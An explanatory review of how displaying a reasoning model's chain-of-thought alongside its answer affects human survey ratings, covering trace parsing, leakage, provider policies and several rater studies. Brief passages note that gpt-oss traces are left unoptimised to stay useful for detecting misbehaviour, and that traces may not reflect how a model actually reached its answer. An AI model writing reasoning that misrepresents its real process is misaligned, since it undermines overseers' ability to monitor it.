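# How Showing a Model's Chain-of-Thought Affects Human Ratings of Reasoning Models

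## What is a reasoning trace, and how does it end up in front of a rater?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write an extended working text before it gives its answer. The working text is called the reasoning trace, or visible chain-of-thought, and the part addressed to the user is the final answer. Researchers often compare language models by survey-based evaluation, in which people read the outputs and score or compare them in a questionnaire. The survey's designer has to decide what counts as the output. In an unseparated display, raters see the trace and answer as one continuous text, with no label, box or break between them. Their scores may then reflect the trace as much as the answer, and differences that have little to do with the answers can distort a comparison between models. There is fairly little evidence on how often this happens or whether it raises or lowers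 scores.

### One stream of text

A language model produces its output token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and a reasoning model writes its reasoning in that same output. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) writes that traces "really are just text" and that training teaches the model to write into a scratchpad as part of its response, before the final answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) describe the model as generating one sequence *y*, in which special control tokens mark off a block of thinking. Software uses those tokens to split *y* into a trace *r* and an answer *a*. Their study tested whether models refuse harmful requests, and they judged only *a*.

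Suppose someone asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 95 minutes. An invented output, with the control tokens put into words, might run:

> *(trace begins)* They want an arrival time. 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. 14:50 plus an hour is 15:50, plus 35 minutes is 16:15. Wait, 50 and 35 make 85, so 16:25. Should I mention time zones? Probably not. *(trace ends)* The train arrives at 16:25.

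Without the two marks in italics, the text is a paragraph that contains a wrong time, a correction, a concern about time zones and then the answer. The final answer is the same five words in both versions.

Many open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) mark off the trace with a pair of tags. The opening tag is the word "think" in angle brackets, and the closing tag adds a slash before the word. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) prints samples from Qwen3-32B. In one of them, the trace works through a geometry problem and states a boxed "final answer" before the closing tag, and the answer appears again after it, so anyone who sees the joined text reads the conclusion twice. The opening tag may also be missing from the output. Ronacher describes a program for running DeepSeek models that writes the opening tag itself, at the end of the prompt. A parser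 that searches the model's output for a matched pair of tags will then find only the closing one.

The second format belongs to gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every message is labeled with a channel that indicates who should see it: "analysis" for the trace, "commentary" for calls to outside tools such as a weather service, and "final" for the answer. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's comparison of the published template with OpenAI's format guide, quotes a passage saying that the model may also use the commentary channel for a "preamble", a short notice telling the user what it is about to do. An evaluator therefore has to decide how to classify the preamble, which is neither trace nor final answer.

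OpenAI did not directly optimise the content of gpt-oss reasoning traces, because it wanted them to stay useful for detecting misbehaviour. As a result, the traces can contain invented facts and language that violates OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI tells developers not to show them to users without first filtering, moderating or summarising them, so a survey that shows raters a raw trace goes against this advice.

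### From the model to the questionnaire

Between the model and the rater lie four stages: generation, parsing, storage and rendering. The boundary can disappear at any of them.

Generation fails when the output hits its length limit too early, a risk with reasoning models because their traces are long. OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss model averaged over 20,000 tokens of working per problem on a competition mathematics test. In its current developer guide, OpenAI warns that a response can run out of tokens before any visible text appears, and recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. Someone who keeps a limit that suited an ordinary chat model gets a blank answer from OpenAI. An open-weight model with the same limit returns a partial trace with no closing marker, and a program that treats everything outside a complete pair of markers as the answer will show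 the rater the unfinished working.

At the parsing stage, the software that serves the model looks for the markers and puts the reasoning and the answer in separate fields. If it misses the markers, the two arrive together. *Fixing LM Studio gpt-oss Model Outputting Mixed Reasoning Content* describes a case in which gpt-oss was asked to correct the punctuation of dictated Chinese. It returned several lines of English deliberation about commas and question marks, then the corrected sentence, separated only by a line break. In a report on NVIDIA's developer forum, another user found a control token in the answer text and no reasoning field at all. These two bug reports show that the fault occurs, but not how common it is. Data cleaning can cause a subtler version. If an evaluator deletes stray tags by search-and-replace, the text inside them remains, so the column looks clean even though every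 trace in it has become part of an answer.

Storing traces is also a problem because there was never a standard place to put them. The Mozilla.ai post *Standardized Reasoning Content* explains that most of the industry had copied OpenAI's interface for requesting completions, which had no field for reasoning, so each provider handled traces in its own way. Cerebras, which hosts open-weight models, offers up to three settings depending on the model. "Parsed" returns the trace and answer in separate fields, "raw" leaves the trace in the answer text, and "hidden" drops the trace. For gpt-oss, the raw setting joins the trace and answer with no separator. People can easily do the same by hand when they copy outputs into a spreadsheet with a single "response" column.

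OpenAI's interface lets developers label each assistant message as commentary or as the final answer. OpenAI warns that in long or tool-heavy tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a missing label can cause a preamble to be treated as the final answer.

Rendering is the last step and the easiest to overlook. Most survey tools display text as a web page, and browsers hide tags they don't recognize while still showing the text inside them. They also collapse line breaks by default. The think tags can therefore be present in the researcher's data file but missing from the rater's screen.

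### Trace leakage

All the faults so far come from how the output is handled, and careful software would prevent them. In trace leakage, the model itself writes working text in the part of the output meant for the final answer, so even a parser that works perfectly will deliver it to the rater. Ronacher explains that this can happen because the placement of working text is a learned convention, and no mechanism keeps it out of the answer.

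The broadest measurements come from *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models on 2,415 questions about images, once with thinking mode on and once with it off. The study discarded any trace that was returned separately and had another language model inspect the rest of the response. That model counted draft analysis, self-correction and explicit thinking markers as leakage, but not concise, polished explanations.

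| Model | Answers with leaked working, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% | 1.9% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Leakage was higher with thinking off in all 25 models. The absolute rates call for some caution, because Wang and colleagues picked questions that tended to provoke failures, and they state that the rates do not estimate what happens in everyday use. Seed-2.0-Pro inspected all the answers, including its own, which may partly explain its low rate. Newer models may also behave better. The differences between models are harder to dismiss, since all of them faced the same questions and the same inspector, and a comparison depends on those differences. If a survey used these questions to compare "non-thinking" models, nearly half of Kimi's answers would contain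 visible working, but almost none of GPT-5.5's would.

Training may partly explain the leakage. When Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model further with a reward for correct answers only, leakage with thinking off rose from 25.8% to 33.8%. Adding a small penalty for leaked reasoning and other untidy output brought it to 24.5%, about where it started. A reward for correctness alone doesn't discourage the model from reasoning in its answer, and doing so presumably helps it get the answer right.

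Lei and colleagues tested whether six models stop reasoning in text when told to, using yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They counted a response as containing explicit inference if even one step of reasoning appeared before the answer, which is a much looser criterion than leakage. With thinking switched off, about 5% of yes/no responses, 46% of multiple-choice responses and 99.7% of open-ended responses contained explicit inference. The open-ended questions were mathematics problems, where most people would want a short derivation before the result. But question format had an effect of its own. When the team reworded the same multiple-choice items for Qwen3-32B, explicit inference appeared in 37% of responses to the yes/no versions and 90% of responses to the open-ended ones. How much reasoning a rater sees therefore depends on how the survey phrases its questions as well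 as on which models it includes.

Instructing models to give only the answer changes the answers themselves, so it cannot isolate the display effect, which is the change in a model's rating caused by how its output is shown, with the final answer held fixed. On open-ended questions, this instruction cut accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and 62% of responses still contained explicit inference. Forcing four of the models to begin with "The answer is" cut accuracy from 84% to 33%.

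### What each provider returns

Evaluators cannot show raters every model's trace, because several companies do not release it. The table shows what companies release through their APIs as of late 2026, since most evaluators collect outputs there. The companies' chat applications may show something different.

| Model | Working text available | Unless the developer asks otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT reasoning models | Summary, never the trace | Nothing |
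| Anthropic's Claude | Summary, never the trace | Nothing, on many models |
| Google's Gemini | Summary, sometimes missing | Varies |
| Kimi K3, hosted by Cerebras | Full trace | Full trace, separate field |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, hosted by Cerebras | Full trace | Full trace, separate field |
| gpt-oss-120b, hosted by Cerebras | Full trace | Varies with the host |

OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of its GPT models and provides a summary only on request. Anthropic's thinking blocks also contain a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and are empty by default for many models. Google describes its optional summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts", and *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of its developer guide, tells programmers to expect some thought blocks without a summary. Access to raw reasoning depends more on whether a model's weights are open than on which company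 made it, since OpenAI also has open-weight models whose raw reasoning is available.

A summary also differs from a raw trace in more than length. In OpenAI's own example, the question is the capital of France. The summary runs to about seventy-five words for a six-word answer, and it includes a plan to be brief and a thought about adding some Parisian charm. A survey that shows "the reasoning" for every model would put this polished first-person note and several thousand words of Kimi's raw working under the same label.

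### Scales, pairs and confounds

The rater's task depends on the form of the survey. In a rating-scale survey, the rater scores each output separately. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed people five worked examples, each with a question, an answer and a trace, and asked for scores from 1 to 5 on statements such as "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion". A separate group of 25 people rated each of the four kinds of trace. In a pairwise survey, the rater sees two outputs for the same question and picks the better one. Analysts then often fit a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the choices into one strength score per model.

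Either form needs a target quantity, which is what the evaluation sets out to measure. Bhambri and colleagues were evaluating the trace itself, so they had to show it on the screen. Most surveys that rank models are designed to measure something else, usually the quality of the final answer or the experience of using the product. What raters should see can therefore depend on the target.

Survey designers commonly blind raters, which means hiding everything that might sway their judgment except the thing being judged. Lei and colleagues thoroughly blinded the five people who checked their automatic measurements. These annotators saw the question and the text before the answer, but not the model's name, its settings, the answer or whether it was correct. In a comparison of models, blinding usually means removing the names. That is weak protection if only one model's outputs begin with three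 pages of "wait, let me check", because raters can tell which outputs come from the same source, and some will guess the source. The extra pages may also affect the ratings of people who don't guess.

This is a confound: a factor that varies together with the thing being compared, so that its effect is mistaken for a difference between models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A averages 3.4 on a five-point scale and model B averages 3.9, and that raters saw A's trace joined to its answer but only the answer from B. If the two influences simply add, then

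*score of A − score of B = (q*<sub>A</sub> *− q*<sub>B</sub>*) + (d*<sub>A</sub> *− d*<sub>B</sub>*)*

where *q* is the score that the final answer would earn alone and *d* is the display effect. The survey yields one number, −0.5, for the sum of two unknown differences. A's answers may be half a point worse. They may equally be as good as B's, with the visible working costing A half a point, perhaps because raters took a discarded guess for part of the answer. And if raters like to see working, A's answers are worse by more than half a point. More raters would make the −0.5 more precise without helping to divide it. If both models appear in the same format the display term may still not vanish, since a rambling trace and a tidy one can have different effects, but showing only the final answers sets it to zero, provided that no working has leaked into them.

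## Have surveys recorded lower scores for models whose reasoning was visible?

No published survey appears to report that a model scored lower because raters saw its trace mixed with its answer. People who claim this has happened are inferring it from cases where a reasoning model did worse than expected and raters saw, or may have seen, its trace.

To test whether showing a model's reasoning lowers its scores, a survey would have to describe exactly what raters saw and also collect scores for the same answers without the trace. None of the closest surveys collected scores without the trace, and several leave it unclear what was on the screen. They compare different models, whose displays may also have differed. Most of the comparisons involve R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek's website showed users R1's full trace, while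 OpenAI's showed only a summary of its models' reasoning, so a gap in scores between R1 and an OpenAI model may partly reflect the display. The comparisons can still show whether models with visible reasoning tend to score lower, and mostly these models do not.

### A full trace against a summary

*Punching Above Its Weight* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to attributing a low score to visible reasoning, but the model that showed less of its reasoning did worse. Li, Chu and colleagues wrote 20 questions about pancreatic cancer from American treatment guidelines. In February 2025, they put the questions to R1 and OpenAI's o1 on the companies' chat websites and asked for accurate, brief answers.

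Two pancreatic surgeons scored the answers from 1 to 5. Two other physicians, who had expertise in generative AI, scored only the reasoning, without seeing the questions or the answers. They judged how well it followed "a structured and logical flow", how many errors it contained, and how well the model dealt with them. Nobody told the four raters which model had produced which text. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equal.

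| Scale | R1, median | o1, median | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer | 5 | 5 | 0.527 |
| Safety of the answer | 5 | 5 | 0.285 |
| Comprehensiveness of the answer | 5 | 4.5 | 0.015 |
| Logical coherence of the reasoning | 5 | 4 | below 0.001 |
| Error handling in the reasoning | 5 | 4 | below 0.001 |

R1 received full marks on both reasoning scales for 15 of the 20 questions, and o1 did so for one. R1 never scored below 4 on either scale, while o1 scored as low as 1.

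For o1, the physicians read a summary written by a second AI model. Li and colleagues call this "one possible reason" for the lower rating. They also point out that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on examples chosen for readability, but they tested neither explanation.

The wording of the scales makes the first explanation plausible. Reasoning got a middling mark for coherence if the reader had to infer missing steps, and a summary leaves steps out by design. On the error scale, the top mark allowed for small mistakes if the model recognized and corrected them "within the thought process". o1 may have corrected itself repeatedly in its raw trace without the summary showing it. So the physicians were partly scoring how much of the reasoning each company publishes. Li and colleagues' conclusion that R1 has "enhanced reasoning capabilities" doesn't follow from comparing R1's reasoning with a summary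 of o1's. They note that o1 sometimes reached a correct answer without a coherent visible argument, and they accept that the summary may not cover all of its reasoning.

The blinding was also weaker for the reasoning than for the answers, because physicians who know generative AI are the most likely to recognize R1's style of reasoning. Nobody asked the physicians whether they had recognized it.

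R1's answers had a median length of 544 characters, too short to contain a typical trace, so the surgeons apparently scored the final answers alone. The two models tied for accuracy and safety. No surgeon scored the same answer with the trace attached, so we can infer little from the tie about how showing the trace affects scores. The tie also isn't strong evidence that the models were equally good, because there were only 20 questions and both medians were at the top of the scale, where a better model could not have a higher median.

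### Twenty minutes on each model's website

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models*, ran a larger survey that was closer to everyday use. University students chose a research task in their own field, such as a literature review or a proposal for a new hypothesis, and worked on it with one model for 20 minutes. They then filled in a questionnaire, scoring nine qualities from 1 ("very weak") to 5 ("very strong"). The total score is the average of the nine. The team collected about 540 evaluations of four models in Chinese and English, roughly 150 for each of three models and 90 for Gemini 2.5, which had three evaluators per task in each language instead of five.

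| | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.5 | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 4.30 | 4.09 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| Assistance efficiency | 4.13 | 3.59 | 3.80 | 4.05 |
| Feedback adaptability | 4.19 | 3.64 | 3.75 | 4.09 |
| Response timeliness | 4.44 | 4.22 | 4.17 | 3.90 |
| Expression naturalness | 4.40 | 4.44 | 4.26 | 3.88 |
| Comprehensiveness | 4.41 | 4.21 | 4.21 | 3.66 |
| Exploration depth | 4.26 | 3.98 | 4.10 | 3.45 |

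The most useful comparison here is between R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, because the two companies had such different policies on showing reasoning. R1 trails by 0.34 on adapting to feedback and by 0.25 on efficiency, meaning how well the model saves the user time. The efficiency gap could reflect a penalty for visible reasoning. R1 leads on the other seven qualities, including naturalness, by 0.38. Guo and colleagues define naturalness as being natural, coherent and highly readable, so a rambling trace should lower that score the most. If it did lower the score, R1's answers must have been good enough to more than make up for it.

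The efficiency gap has other possible causes. Evaluators complained that features such as DeepThink, the setting that turns on R1's reasoning on DeepSeek's website, took longer than the standard modes and gave less depth and accuracy than they had hoped for. A user who waits for a model to reason loses that time whether or not the working is on the screen. Gemini scored even lower than R1 on efficiency. Waiting doesn't fit neatly either, since R1 beat o3-mini on timeliness, which is supposed to measure how promptly the model responds. (Guo and colleagues write in their discussion that o3-mini led on timeliness, but their own table puts it last.)

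A bigger obstacle is that Guo and colleagues never describe what reasoning evaluators saw on the screen. The complaints about DeepThink suggest that at least some evaluators used it, and the comparison with standard modes suggests that they didn't always use it. DeepSeek's website would normally have shown the reasoning separately from the answer, so even a clear penalty for R1 would be little evidence of how ratings change when the two are run together in one text.

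The evaluators also knew which model they were using. They chose their own tasks and held their own conversations, so no two of them rated the same text. Some said that Grok 3's rhetorical questions and encouraging remarks made it more engaging, which is unrelated to its trace. The published scores have no margins of error, so the 0.01 difference between R1 and Gemini is no reason to rank one above the other. Guo and colleagues can reasonably claim that these students had a better experience with Grok 3 than with o3-mini, since a visible trace is part of the product. But nobody can tell how much of R1's score of 4.08 came from its answers and how much from showing its trace.

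### Political slant

The largest of the surveys asked about political bias. The political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare outputs from 24 language models on 30 political topics and say which way the outputs leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from head-to-head comparisons of anonymized outputs. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views.

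*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later study that reused some of the same responses, shows that at least two of the 24 were reasoning models, R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Only R1 came with a trace that the original researchers could have shown, and it is unclear whether they removed it. Polarization Research Lab describes the outputs as anonymized, but that could mean removing the models' names without removing their reasoning.

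Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that average ratings for DeepSeek's and Google's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Raters saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with about four times the perceived slant of Google's. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose reasoning was hidden, ranked as the second most slanted individual model. These results don't fit the idea that seeing R1's reasoning trace, if it was shown, made raters more suspicious, because DeepSeek should then have scored badly.

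The 180,126 judgments can't show that visible reasoning makes a model look fair, because they all concern whatever text was on the screen, and the raters may have seen no trace. It also isn't obvious which way a trace would push a judgment of slant. A trace that works through the case for and against the death penalty could make the answer look balanced, while one that includes a note about which side's terminology to use could make the same answer look calculated.

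Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,208 Americans to rate eight models' responses to 60 questions, including some of the responses from the slant survey. Fifteen of the questions came from that survey, and 45 were about everyday values, such as whether honesty matters or how to raise children. Participants were asked a different question about each response: "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" They answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The team sorted participants into groups with similar views and counted a view as covered if its group gave the response an average of at least 4. A model's score is the share of views it covered. A second version weights each view by the number of people who hold it.

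The comparison with DeepSeek V3 is interesting because V3 comes from the same company but doesn't write out a long trace first.

| Share of views covered | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Political questions, all views equal | 0.309 | 0.219 |
| Everyday questions, all views equal | 0.433 | 0.492 |
| Political questions, weighted | 0.249 | 0.269 |
| Everyday questions, weighted | 0.504 | 0.617 |

This table is weak evidence of a penalty for visible reasoning. R1 is behind in three of the four rows, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested each model against the average of all eight, and R1 didn't differ significantly from that average in any row or on the full set of 60 questions. They also don't mention whether R1's trace was on the screen. If it was, the extra text could have helped R1, since a trace that runs through several opinions before settling on an answer gives more people a chance to find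 their own. R1's large lead in the first row would fit that explanation about as well as the other three rows fit a penalty, but both explanations are doubtful because so little is known about the display.

o4-mini gives a firmer result. On the 15 political questions it covered more views than any other model, using some of the same responses that had helped make it the second most slanted in the earlier survey. Across the seven models that the two studies share, the less slanted models tended to cover fewer views. The correlation was only −0.41, which could easily be chance with seven models. But o4-mini's own reversal shows how far a model's standing can move when researchers keep the text and change the question.

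### Readability and reasoning quality

A visible trace can lower an output's readability score while raising its reasoning score. Readability depends on how much the rater has to get through and how hard it is to find the point. A trace adds length, abandoned attempts and working notes not meant for the reader, so the rater has good reason to mark the output down. To score reasoning quality without a trace, the rater has to rely on whatever explanation the answer contains, which may be a single sentence. A visible trace gives the rater steps to check, and perhaps a mistake that the model corrected. One rater could sensibly give the same output a 2 for readability and a 5 for reasoning, with both scores reflecting more than the final answer.

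Surveys that average several scales can hide this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible trace costs a model 0.4 points on efficiency and 0.5 on naturalness, and adds 0.4 on comprehensiveness and 0.5 on exploration depth. In a survey with nine equally weighted scales like Guo and colleagues', the effect on the total is

*(−0.4 − 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 9 = 0*

Four scales moved by about half a point each, but the total did not change. Showing the same trace would lower the model's score by 0.45 if the questionnaire covered only efficiency and naturalness, and raise it by 0.45 if it covered only comprehensiveness and depth. Whether visible reasoning lowers ratings therefore depends on which qualities are rated.

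Medical researchers have compared DeepSeek and ChatGPT in a fair number of studies, usually with specialists as raters, and the results are mixed.

*Battle of the artificial intelligence* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest description of a model presenting its reasoning with its answer. The study put 25 questions about urinary incontinence to ChatGPT-4.0 and DeepSeek, and three urologists scored the results. For DeepSeek, V3 answered the first ten questions and R1 answered the other 15, which were clinical cases. R1 presented its reasoning, which averaged 444 words, before each "formal response". DeepSeek scored higher than ChatGPT for overall quality, 4.76 against 4.32 on a five-point scale. However, DeepSeek's average combines V3 and R1, and the paper leaves unclear whether the urologists scored the reasoning or only the formal responses.

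In Cao and colleagues' study, urologists judged 11 of R1's 15 case answers fully compliant with clinical guidelines, compared with 13 of ChatGPT's. An answer lost full compliance if it included material that the guidelines didn't cover, even if nothing in it contradicted them. A trace that added 444 words could plausibly lower R1's score this way, if the urologists counted it. But the difference is only two answers (*p* = 0.651). Cao and colleagues saw the reasoning as a probable benefit because it lets users check whether R1 has understood their question, and they called for studies to test whether it also helps users understand the basis for the answer.

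One study probably shows how readable people find R1's answers without the trace. In *Evaluating Generative AI Large Language Models for Urticaria Management*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) had 29 dermatologists and 38 other people rate answers from R1 and GPT-4o to 12 questions about hives, in Chinese. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. Among the non-dermatologists, 70% of R1's ratings for simplicity were "excellent", against 55% of GPT-4o's. For comprehensibility, the figures were 73% and 65%. The reported length of R1's responses ranged from 309 to 1,098 words, and they were shorter than GPT-4o's on 11 of the 12 questions. These lengths suggest that the raters saw only the final answers, though Yang and colleagues don't say so.

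If that is right, R1's answers can be easy to read without the reasoning trace, at least in Chinese and compared with GPT-4o's. A survey in which R1 scored poorly on readability would then be a good reason to check whether raters saw the trace, but it wouldn't show that they did. Yang and colleagues concede that length may have influenced the simplicity ratings, and different instructions could make R1's answers longer even without a trace.

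*Open-source versus proprietary large language models for academic writing in medicine*, which compared R1 and o1 in neuroradiology, shows a faint version of the split between reasoning and readability. R1 had the higher average across 14 criteria, 3.23 against 3.02, and one of its largest advantages was in reasoning depth. o1 was slightly ahead on readability, 4.05 against 3.95. A visible trace would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would deeper and denser essays from R1. None of the individual differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 14 criteria at once.

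DeepSeek doesn't always score higher when raters judge reasoning. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, three senior orthopedic specialists rated the two models' rationales for their decisions about patients with back pain, without knowing which model had written them. ChatGPT scored 4.55 for understanding and reasoning, and DeepSeek 4.14. The rationales may have been explanations that the researchers asked for, rather than traces. If DeepSeek's were traces, showing them didn't earn it the higher score. Raters can give credit only for reasoning they can see, but they may also judge that reasoning to be poor.

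## Why might raters mark down an answer when they see the working?

A visible trace could lower the rating of a good answer in at least six ways. No published study appears to have linked a lower score for a final answer to any one of them, because experiments on how people read traces mostly tested whether readers could follow the reasoning or find a mistake in it. The effort of reading a long trace has the most direct evidence, while there is no evidence that raters recognize a model from its trace. The sample traces below are invented unless they are attributed to a named study.

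### A discarded idea taken for the answer

A trace contains ideas that the model tries out and drops. Someone asks whether thawed chicken can go back in the freezer, and the rater sees:

> Refreezing thawed chicken is risky, so tell them to throw it away. But that's only if it thawed on the counter. If it thawed in the fridge, refreezing is fine. You can refreeze chicken that thawed in the fridge.

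Only the last sentence is the final answer, and the only sign that the advice has changed is the word "though". A rater who reads quickly may remember the advice to throw the chicken away and score the output as wrong or overcautious.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to read R1's traces for three short problems, one as plain text and two as interactive diagrams that grouped and summarized the steps. One task was to find the step at which the model became confident of its answer. Eleven people found it in the plain text, 13 with one diagram and 8 with the other, so the diagrams didn't reliably help. These readers could also open a separate panel with the final answer, which raters can't do when the display doesn't separate the reasoning from the answer.

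A larger experiment shows how badly people can misjudge what a trace is doing. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, had R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 easy math problems and split the traces into sentences. To find out whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. Sentence *s*<sub>c</sub> influences sentence *s*<sub>t</sub> if

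*M(q, s*<sub>1</sub>*, …, s*<sub>t−1</sub>*)* and *M(q, s*<sub>1</sub>*, …, s*<sub>t−1</sub> *without s*<sub>c</sub>*)*

differ in meaning, where *M* is the next sentence that the model writes, given the question *q* and the trace so far. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random variation couldn't account for a difference.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced the target. A hint showed how the target would have begun without that sentence. Participants picked the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, that choice was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%). Participants did better on R1's traces,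 at 37.8%, than on Qwen3's, at 20.9%, which is below chance. Neither a scientific background nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference.

One of the published questions shows why the task is hard. In it, James runs three 60-meter sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though the earlier sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem is an obvious choice.

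This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn how a model works from its trace, but scoring an answer is easier. A rater can see that the model suggested throwing the chicken away and later rejected the idea, even without knowing which sentence prompted the change. Levy and colleagues give a reason to distrust scores for a model's "reasoning process", since traces may not reflect how the model reached its answer and readers can't reliably see how the parts of a trace depend on one another. They didn't test whether readers mistake a rejected idea for the model's conclusion.

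### A correction taken for a contradiction

Sometimes the rater notices both the discarded claim and the one that replaced it, and concludes that the model can't make up its mind. Take a question about how much flour a recipe needs for six people:

> That makes 300 g of flour. Wait, the recipe serves four and they want six, so 450 g. Use 450 g of flour.

The model made a mistake and then fixed it. A rater who reads the whole passage as advice to the user will see two different quantities and may reasonably mark it down for inconsistency.

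People react to contradictions in visible reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one case each: a picture and short text describing a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. They had planted a contradiction in some of the reasoning. Workers who read reasoning without a planted flaw rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.21 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.52 for those who read contradictory reasoning. Trust in the system to make similar judgments was also lower among those who read contradictory reasoning, at 2.33 compared with 3.23.

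The drop in agreement is the closest thing to evidence that a flaw in the working can lower people's judgment of the conclusion. But unlike the flour trace, the reasoning Park and colleagues showed people left its contradictions unresolved. They also asked people whether the reasoning contained an error before asking whether they agreed with the verdict, which may have encouraged people to count any error against it. The effect might be smaller in a survey that asks only for an overall score.

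Some people who reported an error may not have read more carefully than those who didn't. Among people who saw flawed reasoning of any kind, those who reported an error gave an average agreement of 3.30, and those who didn't gave 4.08, close to the figure for unflawed reasoning. Noticing the flaw may have lowered people's agreement, or people who already disliked the verdict may have looked harder for something wrong with the argument.

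In a small experiment reported in *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) built three versions of a chatbot: one that typed quickly and smoothly, one that hesitated, and one that hesitated and edited its own text as it typed. Participants liked the self-editing version best and took the editing as a sign of intelligence. They liked the version that only hesitated least, and some called it "dumb".

That is weak evidence about traces. The edits were random changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym, and the final message was clean, whereas a trace leaves the 300 g visible. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people dislike self-correction itself, and scoring instructions can allow for it, as they did in the pancreatic cancer study.

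Some participants in Felder and colleagues' study had more doubts about the answer after seeing the model hesitate and repeatedly check itself. But most said they trusted the answer more once they understood how the model had reached it, although several of them were praising the diagrams rather than the plain text.

### Length and repetition

A trace can be correct throughout and still irritate the reader. Asked whether 91 is a prime number, a model might produce:

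> 91 divided by 7 is 13, so no. Let me double-check. 7 times 13 is 91. Another way: 70 and 21 are both multiples of 7, and they add up to 91. So it isn't prime. 91 is not a prime number.

The rater has now read the same conclusion three times, and a scale for concision or clarity gives them somewhere to record their annoyance.

Real traces do this at much greater length. In one that Felder and colleagues print, R1 calculates that a girl needs $5 more to buy a wallet. It then redoes the sums, rereads the question and sets up an equation, getting $5 each time. In two of the three traces that their participants read, checking and reworking made up 65% and 88% of the steps. Fifteen of the 18 readers reported unnecessary or redundant steps in the plain text. The median workload score was 20.5 for the plain text and 12.5 for the better of the two diagrams, where a higher score means more work.

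*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives the clearest figures on reading effort. It reports a survey with the four-group design described earlier. The questions were about overlapping events, such as whom a man worked for while he also worked at a certain university. One group read raw R1 traces, the second read summaries of those traces, and the third read explanations of them written after the fact. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the summaries and the explanations. The fourth group read "verified" traces, which a program built from a template so that every step was correct. All scores run from 1 to 5.

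| | Raw R1 trace | Summary | After-the-fact explanation | Verified trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

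Raw traces came last on every measure. Across all the questions about interpretability they averaged 3.39, and across the three about workload they averaged 4.59, close to the top of the scale. (The published table labels its figures as medians, but they look like averages.)

The third row is odd because readers of the raw traces were the most likely to feel that steps were missing, even though a summary leaves material out by design. Perhaps they stopped following the argument and thought it had a gap. Or perhaps the effort of reading made them dislike the trace in general, so they gave it low scores on every question. If so, frustration could plausibly lower ratings of the answer too, but this is a guess because Bhambri and colleagues didn't collect scores for the answers.

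The table also can't separate the effect of length from everything else that changes when someone tidies up a trace. A summary is shorter, but it also leaves out the false starts and filler. The verified traces had an even bigger advantage, because they did little more than name the type of question and quote the relevant fact. The survey does show that people find raw traces tiring and hard to follow, even when their only task was to read five of them.

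### Giving up before the answer

Raters may mark down an answer because they stop reading the working before they reach it. For example, an output might spend 900 words on whether a tenant may withhold rent, leaning one way and then the other, and give its advice only in the last two lines. A rater with forty outputs to score might read the first screen, see no advice and give the output a low score.

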